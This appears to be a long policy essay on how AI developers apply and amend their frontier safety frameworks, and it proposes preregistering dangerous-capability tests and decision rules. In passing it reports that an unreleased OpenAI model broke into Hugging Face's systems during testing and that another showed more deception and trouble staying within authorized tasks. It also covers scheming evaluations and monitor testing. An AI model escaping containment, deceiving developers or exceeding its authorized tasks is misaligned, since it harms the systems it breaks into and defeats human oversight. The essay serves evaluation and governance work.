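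But saturation does not excuse how Anthropic used judgment in February. Without building any new tests, the company could have offered more answer options, worded the questions neutrally and followed up with everyone. Evaluators can also replace saturated tests to some extent. Kinniment and colleagues measured public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, including tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day. In its review of the February report, METR suggested that Anthropic look for signs of acceleration by tracking how efficient its algorithms were becoming and how much it spent on different parts of its research.

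Saturated tests also still provide some evidence that a model is dangerous. Anthropic had chosen its cutoff scores because a model well short of the threshold was unlikely to reach them, so reaching them should have made it more worried. This holds even though Anthropic wrote that the tests could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. A developer that sets such tests aside and starts again with a survey loses this evidence.

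A developer can also apply the safeguards without settling whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic partly did this. After the previous model, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every more capable frontier model, to the standard the threshold would have required, so that its compliance would not depend on "difficult and subjective" assessments. It wrote one for Opus 4.6 and released the model with the protections of its third safety level, which Mowshowitz thought was the correct level despite criticizing the process. The weaknesses of the survey therefore mattered less for that release than for the later claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

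Treating a doubtful case as a crossing has drawbacks, since some safeguards slow down research or delay useful products. These drawbacks seem worth accepting when the threshold requires a written safety case or better security. The choice is much harder when it would require a developer to stop training.

### Who should judge

At Anthropic, the responsible scaling officer and the chief executive decided whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the danger threshold, after one internal team had written a report and another had criticized it. Employees, including executives, can give valuable evidence because they know the model well. But they are poor judges of whether it has crossed the threshold, since their company wants to release it and benefits if they decide it has not.

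Outside judges have less at stake, but they depend on the developer for evidence. In September, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, based primarily on information from Anthropic and background knowledge of earlier models. Anthropic provided information including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could review and edit the text. An outsider in this position can check the company's reasoning but may not notice what the company left out.

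METR's work published in November is a better example. METR had internal measurements, interviews and the private version of the company's argument, and it chose its own methods and conclusions. Its team still disagreed about the answer, so an outside judge does not make a vague threshold precise. But the public learns more from disagreement among outsiders with no model to release than from a company's unanimous answer about its own model.

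METR's verdict applied to July 15 but came 16 weeks later, too late to affect decisions about those models. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report.

It would probably be best for employees to give their estimates to an outside evaluator, who would ask any follow-up questions and decide, before release, whether the evidence rules out that the model has crossed the threshold. If the evaluator cannot decide, the developer should act as though the model has crossed it. Company executives could still disagree in public, but they would no longer decide what an awkward answer means.

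## Safety frameworks that companies can amend

Developers write their own safety frameworks and mostly decide for themselves when to amend them, so a developer that cannot rule out that its model has crossed a threshold can change the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ninth version of that policy since September 2023 and the fifth since February 2026.

### The skeptic's argument

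A commitment may give outsiders little assurance if its author can amend it before breaching it. A skeptic would reason as follows.

1. The company can amend the commitment without anyone else's consent.
2. It can do so right up to the moment when the commitment would get in its way, so it never has to break its word.
3. It is most tempted to amend the commitment when keeping it would be expensive.
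4. When keeping it is cheap, the company would probably have done the safe thing anyway.

If all this is true, the commitment adds little to what the company would have done without it.

The first premise is accurate for Anthropic. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since April 2026 Anthropic has needed the trust's approval for its choice of outside reviewers, but not to amend the policy. The second premise is almost as well supported. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company to publishing changes before they took effect. Version 3.4 allows it to publish them the day they take effect.

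The last two premises are about how companies behave, and a rough calculation shows how much they matter. Suppose that a company with a dangerous model would hold it back 60% of the time without having promised anything. A promise can then matter only in the other 40% of cases. If the company amends the promise to free itself in nine out of ten of those cases, the promise raises the 60% to 64%. If it does so in only half of them, the promise raises it to 80%. The figures are invented, but they show why a company's record of keeping promises that were easy to keep is weak evidence that it will keep one that is hard to keep.

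### Reasons to allow amendments

Companies knew very little about the models their first thresholds would apply to. When Anthropic wrote its original policy in 2023, language models were "essentially chat interfaces", and the policy left the higher safety levels largely undefined. It also set a threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. A year later, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not call for stronger safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that only prompted more testing.

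A bad rule can also make testing worse if nobody is allowed to change it. Anthropic's first policy required new evaluations every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late and said the extra time had helped its teams draw out the model's abilities. The next version doubled the interval to six months because, Anthropic said, the old schedule had favored frequent tests over thorough ones. That concern is reasonable, but a three-day overrun is weak justification for adding three months. Anthropic also admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer in the policy, and it dropped the buffer. In both cases it disclosed the shortfall and then changed the rule to fit what its staff had been able to do.

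Mowshowitz argues that companies will never write a strict rule if they can never loosen it. But he wants a much higher bar for loosening rules, especially when a decision is pending. He also expects companies to modify a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

Concern for their reputation is the main thing that might keep companies from amending too freely. A public amendment gives journalists, staff and competitors something to criticize, which should make a company less willing to use one to escape a burdensome promise. This works only if people notice the change and understand it. Anthropic has both abandoned its promise to pause and redefined an "insider" in a footnote, and people are much more likely to notice the first kind of change than the second.

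### Four amendments compared

| Amendment | Old wording | New wording | Stated reason | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No clause on rivals | "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Other developers may change the level of risk | One day before the release of its o3 model |
| Anthropic, May 14, 2025 | Security standard excludes "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It excludes all "sophisticated" and all "state-compromised" insiders | Theft by a few employees adds little to the risks in question | Eight days before Claude Opus 4, the first model released under that standard |
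| Anthropic, version 3 series, from February 24, 2026 | "we will pause training" until the required security is in place | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", about its safety recommendations for the industry | If one company pauses alone, less careful ones set the pace | Two weeks after its report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Anthropic, July 8, 2026 | Unclear whether AI that merely offsets a slowdown in progress could count as "dramatic acceleration" | It does not count | Steady progress may simply continue and not accelerate | One week before the cutoff date of its August risk report |

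Companies release models so often that almost any amendment will be close to a release. The timing matters more when the amendment affects a standard the new model must meet, as one did in May 2025.

### The insider footnote

Anthropic's third safety level requires protection against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Version 2.2 of the company's safety framework changed a footnote so that the standard still covered employees in general but no longer covered sophisticated insiders, who are best placed to steal a model. It defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access.

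Anthropic called this a "minor revision" and gave reasons in the change log. The main danger at this level was that many people might get help with weapons from an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, which reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than from theft of the model's weights. Few employees could steal the weights, so employees added little to the risk.

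This reasoning is plausible but incomplete, because a single employee who stole the weights and published them would also give many people an unguarded model. Anthropic's reason does not depend on whether it could meet the old standard, so the amendment may have corrected a flaw in the standard. But Anthropic made the change eight days before it first had to apply the standard, and it did not publish an assessment of its security under the old wording, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have failed to comply.

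### The end of the unilateral pause

Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to restrict deployment and further training if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. As a last resort, it would delete a model's weights. GovAI describes this as a commitment to pause.

Version 2.2 also said that Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate. In 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of relying on this clause. It acknowledged in version 3.4 that the situation it feared, a careful developer pausing while reckless ones moved ahead, had "not yet arisen".

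Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has, or will soon have, a model above its threshold for automated research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. In practice, Anthropic judges whether either situation exists. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

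Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. A RAND report had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined its future safety levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

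These are serious reasons, and they would have held regardless of Opus 4.6's score. They also support the skeptic's case, because Anthropic withdrew a promise when it concluded that keeping it might become too burdensome. Anthropic did at least narrow its public claim to match. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits the company with openly admitting that it was giving up hard commitments, which he considers better than silently breaking them later or changing them just before a release.

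A promise can change what a company does even if the company is free to amend it. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop increasingly accurate filters for dangerous requests, because staff knew they needed the filters to release the next model. The promise may therefore have had most of its effect before anyone had to decide whether to keep it. This explanation is the company's own, although the filters do exist.

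### Thresholds that move upward

Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed the junior-researcher threshold. Two weeks later, it replaced version 2.2. Version 3.4 no longer includes that threshold. A model now crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace Anthropic's "entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress.

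The change removed a difficult judgment but kept much of the duty that had depended on it. Version 3.4 calls for a written argument, like the one the old threshold required, for a separate category of models that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic discusses the risks from these models in its regular reports.

Anthropic also changed its definition of dramatic acceleration. In version 2.2, the threshold was twice the average pace of progress from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimated that effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in methods, had grown about 35-fold a year over that period. Two years of such growth in one year would be 35², or roughly 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. By version 3.4, it had replaced the average with the fastest sustained pace, measured over at least three generations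 of models. If that pace were one and a half times the old average, a model would have to bring progress to three times the old average to cross the threshold, instead of twice.

The July amendment dealt with a different case. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, but AI keeps it at the old pace. AI has then doubled progress relative to what it would have been, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold. It says the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and offsetting a slowdown might never lead to that. This reasoning is coherent, and the amendment probably did not decide the August verdict, since METR later found that observed progress had sped up. Still, Anthropic settled this ambiguity in its own favor while its models were close to the threshold.

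Anthropic also revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May 2026. Version 2.2 covered models that would substantially help moderately resourced state programs, for example by speeding up existing work. The threshold now depends on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one.

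If Anthropic changed its rules only to correct honest mistakes, some changes should make them stricter, and some have. In 2026 it let the trust request outside reviews and required itself to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports. But these changes cover review and disclosure, while the rules it loosened cover more expensive duties such as pausing. In July, Anthropic also relaxed a disclosure rule, so it now has to share unredacted reports with at least 200 employees rather than all regular staff.

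### Rivals as a reason to relax

OpenAI added the clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, with four conditions. Before making an adjustment, it would confirm that the risk had really changed. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation.

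OpenAI's conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's version 2.2, especially the one about overall risk, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If several companies adopt clauses like this, each can relax its safety requirements a little because another already has, and still truthfully claim to be more careful than the least careful company.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar weakness. The company published version 2.0 on February 4, 2025, a day before it made new Gemini 2.0 models widely available. In it, the company said that some safeguards do little for society unless other developers adopt them too, and that its own adoption might depend on theirs. It also dropped its targets for how often to test, promising only regular evaluations. In the first version, from May 2024, it had aimed to run new evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute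 and every three months of further training.

### OpenAI's rewrite during the Astra evaluations

OpenAI had an obvious opportunity to raise a threshold in the summer of 2026. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Separately, an unreleased OpenAI model had, during testing, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 18, OpenAI said it would "evolve" its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023.

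OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company classified Astra as Critical under its existing framework and released it on September 3 with stronger protections. A skeptic would have expected OpenAI to redefine Critical so that Astra fell below it. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

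Complying delayed some of OpenAI's training and raised its computing costs. According to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covered. But these measures were also a response to a security failure. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

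It is unclear how independent the people applying the framework will be. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but the company was still working on a framework for this.

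### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, the day OpenAI published that proposal, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty keeping to authorized tasks.

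OpenAI gave up a planned release when it could have lowered the pass mark or decided that the tests exaggerated the problem, and outsiders would have had little chance of noticing. This is good evidence against the premise that a company will amend any standard that is expensive to meet. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, said that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases.

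But the case is weaker evidence that published commitments bind. The standard that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra was internal, so readers cannot check how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard again. The public might not hear about it if a company quietly relaxed such a standard. The decision is a reason to raise the earlier calculation's 60% chance that the company would hold back anyway, but it shows less about how much a public promise adds. OpenAI was also under close scrutiny after the Hugging Face breach, and it was able to release a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

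### Scoring what companies promise

A loosened commitment is easier to see if the original was specific. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI tested how specific companies' commitments were. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria for how each company identifies, analyzes, treats and governs risk. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they quoted the framework and explained their reasoning.

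Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so unrealistic demands do not fully explain the low scores.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which makes amendments difficult to judge. Anyone can see when a company raises a stated limit on the chance of a certain disaster, but a company that promises only to keep risk "acceptable" can become more permissive without changing the text. Oversight was also weak. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. The researchers found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and warned that outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening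 when there is no change log.

The scores involve subjective judgment, and they measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a company with a vague framework may still be careful in practice. The scores also go out of date when a company amends its framework. Anthropic replaced its framework, which had scored highest, about two months after the study appeared.

### What the law adds

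California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which makes it harder to change a framework quietly. But the developer still chooses its thresholds, and no official has to agree with the justification. The developer could also loosen a rule, release a model and explain the change afterwards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

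The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and submit updates within five business days, with a change log explaining how and why the framework changed. This is stronger than publication alone because a regulator with legal powers can question the company. Companies still draft their own risk levels and are the first to decide whether a model is acceptable, and the public may see only a summary.

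These duties may not cover the promises that outsiders care about most. Anthropic addresses legal requirements in separate documents, including its *Frontier Compliance Framework*. OpenAI likewise has a *Frontier Governance Framework* in addition to its *Preparedness Framework*, which may define catastrophic risk differently and go further than the law requires. A company could weaken its voluntary document while leaving its legal one unchanged, and SB 53 might not require it to justify the change.

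Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large developers, starting in 2028, to have their catastrophic risk assessments independently audited each year. An auditor can discover that a company ignored its own rules, which readers of a published framework usually cannot, but may not judge whether the rules themselves are adequate. Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual outside review of its policy, but that review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A company could loosen a threshold, follow the new one and still pass such a review.

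### Government rules that nobody can read

Governments can also change the rules of a test, and they may disclose less about the changes than companies do. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

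In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Officials have good reasons to keep some test questions secret, since developers could train their models on them and attackers could learn from them. Those reasons do not justify withholding the standard a model must meet or who may change it.

Because the standard is secret, the public would have no earlier version to compare with the new one if officials changed it to suit a particular company or result. The secrecy does not prove that they have done so. Anthropic's critics, by contrast, can quote the promise that the company withdrew.

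## Preregistration of tests and decision rules

Preregistration means recording a test's question, method and decision rule, with a date, before anyone sees a result. If the organization later changes one of these, readers can compare the new version with the earlier one. The practice is best established in medicine. Kaur traces medicine's demand for large preregistered trials to disasters such as thalidomide, which followed approvals based on small trials that had found no harm.

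Publishing a safety framework achieves part of what preregistration does. The framework usually specifies what follows when a model crosses a threshold (typically safeguards and further evaluation, according to the Frontier Model Forum), but often not the test, number of attempts or score that determines whether the model has crossed it. Anthropic's cutoff scores for Claude Opus 4.6 established only what a low score meant. A preregistered decision rule would also have had to specify what followed from a high score.

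Registering only a study's title, sponsor and start date achieves less than preregistering its tests and decision rules. It makes the study harder to hide, but the researchers can still choose their main result afterwards. A registered report goes further than preregistration. A journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before there are any results, so it can't reject the paper because the results are disappointing.

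### Evidence from medicine and psychology

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the measure a trial is mainly meant to assess. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. All the later trials had registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

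Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to present that measure as the main one, almost half of these trials could have reported success, which is close to the earlier rate.

This is suggestive, but a comparison of two periods cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some alternative explanations. For example, researchers compared treatments with placebos about equally often in both periods. But approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, so the later trials may have tested worse treatments. Researchers also probably registered many of the later trials after the work was under way, since funding for 18 of the 25 began before 2000, the year the registry opened.

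*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary studies. The results supported the article's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary studies and 44% of the registered reports.

Researchers chose which format to use, so this gap does not prove cause either. They may choose a registered report when they already doubt an idea, which would lower the success rate even if the format had no effect. The format also makes two changes at once, fixing the plan and stopping journals from selecting for positive results. Scheel and colleagues call a reduction in publication bias or false positives only "a plausible factor". Evidence is mixed on whether preregistration without advance acceptance lowers the share of positive results in psychology.

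The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes a study in which other researchers rated registered reports higher than comparison articles on 19 criteria. But the center promotes the format, and careful researchers may be more likely to choose it.

Registration also does little if nobody compares the plan with the published article. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *COMPare* for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. In 58 of them, the reported outcomes differed from the planned ones without the article disclosing it. Researchers correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without saying they were new.

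All five journals had endorsed a reporting standard that requires authors to declare such changes. Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. *JAMA* rejected every letter, as did the *New England Journal of Medicine*, whose editors said they used their own judgment about which outcomes to report.

Some of the discrepancies were probably harmless. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge anyone's motives or ask whether a change was sensible, and they counted any openly declared change as correct reporting. They also declared the two outcomes they added at the end of their own study. Checking one trial took them between one and seven hours, and they had no power to correct what they found. An AI registry would need someone who has time to do the checks and is allowed to publish what they find.

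### What to fix before an AI test

Kaur proposes that developers preregister the kinds of harm they are testing for, the harm rate the test should be able to detect, how they will sample, and their decision criteria. Kaur asks for this "before deployment decisions are made", which is too late, because a developer could look at the results, register a rule that the model passes, and only then decide to release it. Developers should register before the first scored run.

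Kaur's own mathematics shows how much freedom a developer has if it sets the decision rule afterwards. To justify release, a test must multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by no more than

τ = 1 / (*L* × *O*₀),

where *L* is how many times worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay an acceptable one, and *O*₀ is the odds of danger before the test. Suppose a clean result cuts the odds to a tenth, and they were even to begin with. That is enough if a wrong release is ten times worse than a needless delay, but far too little if it is a hundred times worse. Neither *L* nor *O*₀ comes from the test, so a developer could get the verdict it wants by choosing them after seeing the result.

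The plan should also identify the exact version of the model, because otherwise a developer could report on whichever version behaved best. An evaluation can cover several versions. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with versions saved before its release, according to the group's page *Scheming research*. The plan should name the tests too. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a particular set of evaluations. Readers can trust that comparison more if Anthropic chose the set before it had the scores.

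The plan should state the elicitation effort and the number of attempts, because outsiders often cannot reconstruct them later. The forum post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* says that developers rarely show whether their elicitation was any good. It also says that Anthropic was very unclear about how it got from Claude Opus 4's test results to the conclusion that it had ruled out dangerous abilities. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact count of harmful results and an exact total.

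Rules for scoring and exclusions should also be preregistered. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how it counted cheating, so a developer with no rule set in advance could have picked almost any number in that range. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting AI evaluations, asks whether a test's creators published a dated plan before they finished building the test. The plan should include their criteria for selecting and excluding tasks.

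Finally, the plan should state what the developer will do after each possible result and name a person who can approve deviations from it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) already asks for clear accountability for decisions based on test results. Whoever approves deviations should preferably work outside the company and should not know the scores when deciding.

A detailed plan can still describe a bad test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, such as that the tasks are a good proxy for the real danger and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. They think developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well. Having outside reviewers assess the plan before testing, as in registered reports, would help because they could object to weak elicitation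 before anyone had a result to defend.

### Testing a developer's stated claims

A decision rule is easier to write when the developer has committed to a definite claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims and publish their findings. The proposal is about scheming, in which a model covertly subverts its developers to pursue goals they did not intend.

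Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest that the model has no propensity to do so.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
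4. The company would detect subversive reasoning.

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, announced in November 2026, covers four matching areas.

Some of these claims are much easier to refute than others. A single confirmed attempt would refute the claim that the model never tried to subvert its developers during internal use. Finding no attempt is weaker evidence, and how weak depends on how thoroughly the evaluators looked, so they should register how many records they will search and by what method. To test whether the company would detect subversive reasoning, evaluators could plant examples of it and count how many the monitors catch. They would have to agree beforehand on how many misses refute the claim.

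The claim about evaluations and red teaming is the hardest to define precisely, because "suggest" does not imply any particular failing score, so a developer could keep making the claim after quite a bad result. A test of this claim is preregistered only if the developer and the evaluator have written down in advance which result would make the developer withdraw it.

### A sample registration

The registration below is invented. It is for a test of whether a model can break into company networks by itself.

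| Item | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Date and earlier runs | The evaluator files this plan on March 1, before any scored run. The developer has already tried the model on three practice networks, which do not count. |
| Claim under test | Model A cannot take control of a well-defended company network without a person guiding it. |
| Model version | The release candidate, identified by a hash of its weights, in a version trained not to refuse. |
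| Elicitation effort | Four outside testers have three weeks to prepare on the practice networks. They may use any method they know or invent. Each scored attempt may use up to 100 million tokens. |
| Attempts | Five attempts at each of ten new simulated networks. |
| Scoring | A network counts as taken if the model gains administrator control in at least one attempt. Two reviewers check each success without knowing the total. |
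| Exclusions | The testers repeat an attempt only after a logged equipment fault. Running out of time counts as a failure. If the model refuses every attempt at a network, the test is inconclusive. |
| Positive control | The testers apply the same procedure to a model known to have the ability. If it takes fewer than two networks, the test is inconclusive. |
| Decision | With 0 or 1 networks taken, the developer may release the model with standard safeguards. With 2 or more, or an inconclusive test, it must first add the safeguards for models above the threshold. |
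| Deviations | A named outside reviewer, who has not seen the scores, must approve any change. The report lists every change and gives the result under the original plan as well. |
| Publication | The evaluator publishes all counts within 30 days, whatever they are. |
| Sealed file | Network designs, planted flaws and attack tools. The evaluator publishes the file's hash with this plan and deposits a copy with a government institute. |

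The line at two networks comes from a calculation. Suppose that a dangerous model would take any given network 40% of the time, an acceptable model would take it 5% of the time, and one network does not affect the next. A dangerous model then takes fewer than two networks, and passes, with a probability of

0.6¹⁰ + 10 × 0.4 × 0.6⁹ ≈ 4.6%.

An acceptable model takes two or more networks, and so fails, about 8.6% of the time. If the developer raised the failure threshold to three networks, a dangerous model would pass about 17% of the time.

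A developer that wants a different line should argue for it before the test, when nobody knows whom the change would favor. Suppose a developer agrees to a line and its model then takes exactly two networks. That result occurs about 12% of the time with a dangerous model and 7% with an acceptable one, so it is only 1.6 times as likely if the model is dangerous. If the developer had put the chance of danger at 10% before the test, that chance would now be only about 15%. The calculation is correct, and it is a reasonable argument for moving the line, but the developer already knew about the 10% when it agreed to the line.

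### Sealed copies

Some parts of a plan are too dangerous to publish, such as working attack tools or a laboratory protocol. Evaluators also need to keep their tasks out of the model's training. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that the developer's model and the evaluator's tests both need protection, and explores cryptographic ways to provide it.

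The simplest tool for showing that a plan has not changed is a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and the method is designed so that nobody can recover the file from the string or construct a second file with the same string. The evaluator publishes the plan's hash before the test. Afterwards, an auditor with permission to see the plan computes the hash again, and a match shows that nobody has altered the plan.

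Hashes have some weaknesses in this role. If a file contains little more than a single number, an outsider can guess it by hashing every likely value, so the evaluator should add a long random string to the file before hashing it. A dishonest developer could publish hashes of several plans and later reveal only the one that suits the result, so the registry should accept one plan per test and number every entry. Whoever holds the only copy of a plan could also lose it or refuse to reveal it.

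Depositing test plans with an outside body solves this last problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement to enforce limits on dangerous AI research. High-risk organizations would register their research plans with a verification authority, which could automate much of the screening to avoid delays like those in medical research review. A body that holds sealed test plans would have an easier job, because it would only have to store and date them.

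Neither a hash nor a deposit shows that the plan came before the first result. A developer can easily run an AI test in secret over a weekend, look at the score and then file a registration, which nobody could do with a large clinical trial. The best defense is for an outside evaluator to withhold the scored tasks from the developer until the registration is public. This is why the sample uses ten new networks, and Kaur similarly recommends that independent bodies hold test sets under controlled access. The sealed part should also be as small as possible. Attack tools may need to stay secret, but the number of attempts and the decision rule rarely do.

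### Surprise and changing threats

Red teams have good reasons to dislike advance plans. Defenders who know about an attack can't be tested properly on whether they would notice it, and an attack chosen months earlier may be out of date. If General Van Riper had filed his plan to strike the American fleet with the controllers of Millennium Challenge 2002, and they had shared it with the defenders, the exercise would have shown little about whether the defenders could see an attack coming.

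This is a strong objection to registering the attack, but the decision rule does not depend on the attack. In the sample plan, the testers may use any method, including one they invent on the last day. The plan fixes how much time they have, what counts as success and what the developer must do if they succeed. This fits Kaur's rule of counting a whole adaptive campaign as one trial.

Joint Forces Command did roughly the opposite in 2002, when it defined success loosely and scripted the enemy's moves. It could have written down beforehand that losing a carrier to a surprise attack would count against operational net assessment, its system for predicting the enemy's reactions. That rule would have left Van Riper just as free to choose his moves, and blue would have learned nothing about his plans from it.

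A plan can become obsolete as threats change. According to UK AISI, developments that can call for testing include new agent software and newly discovered ways to draw out a model's abilities or get around its safeguards. A registration should therefore cover one dated test of one version of a model. When a new method appears, the evaluator can file a new plan and run a new test without changing the old result.

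The objection still partly holds, because someone has to define success in advance, and an inventive red team may cause serious harm that the definition leaves out. For example, the model in the sample might fail to take over any network but still copy the company's customer records, and it would pass under the registered rule.

Separating exploratory from confirmatory testing deals with most of this problem. Exploratory testers look for anything that might go wrong and may change their methods as they learn. Confirmatory testers check a definite claim using a plan fixed beforehand and material that nobody has used to develop the model or the test. (The Frontier Model Forum (2025) uses "confirmatory" to mean an outsider's check of how a developer carried out its own assessment.) Both kinds of testing are necessary, but a developer should not present exploratory results as confirmatory.

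The distinction matters much more for reassuring results than for alarming ones. If testers stumble on a dangerous ability and can reproduce it, the model has that ability, whether or not anyone planned to look for it. According to Kaur, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 1/ε, where ε is the chance of a false positive. With a 5% chance of a false positive, the odds rise 20-fold. A developer should act on such a finding at once, without waiting for a registered test to confirm it. The theft of the customer records would call for safeguards even though the model passed.

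An exploratory search that finds nothing is weaker evidence of safety than a preregistered test that finds nothing, because the testers chose where to look and when to stop, and perhaps which of several searches to report. A developer that wants to claim its model is safe should therefore preregister the test behind the claim.

### Who has preregistered an AI test

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public example of an AI developer or government institute preregistering both a dangerous-capability evaluation and the decision that each result would lead to.

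The laboratory trial with novices by Hong and colleagues comes closest, because they registered its main outcome in advance and kept to it. But it was a research study of models already in use, so no release decision depended on it.

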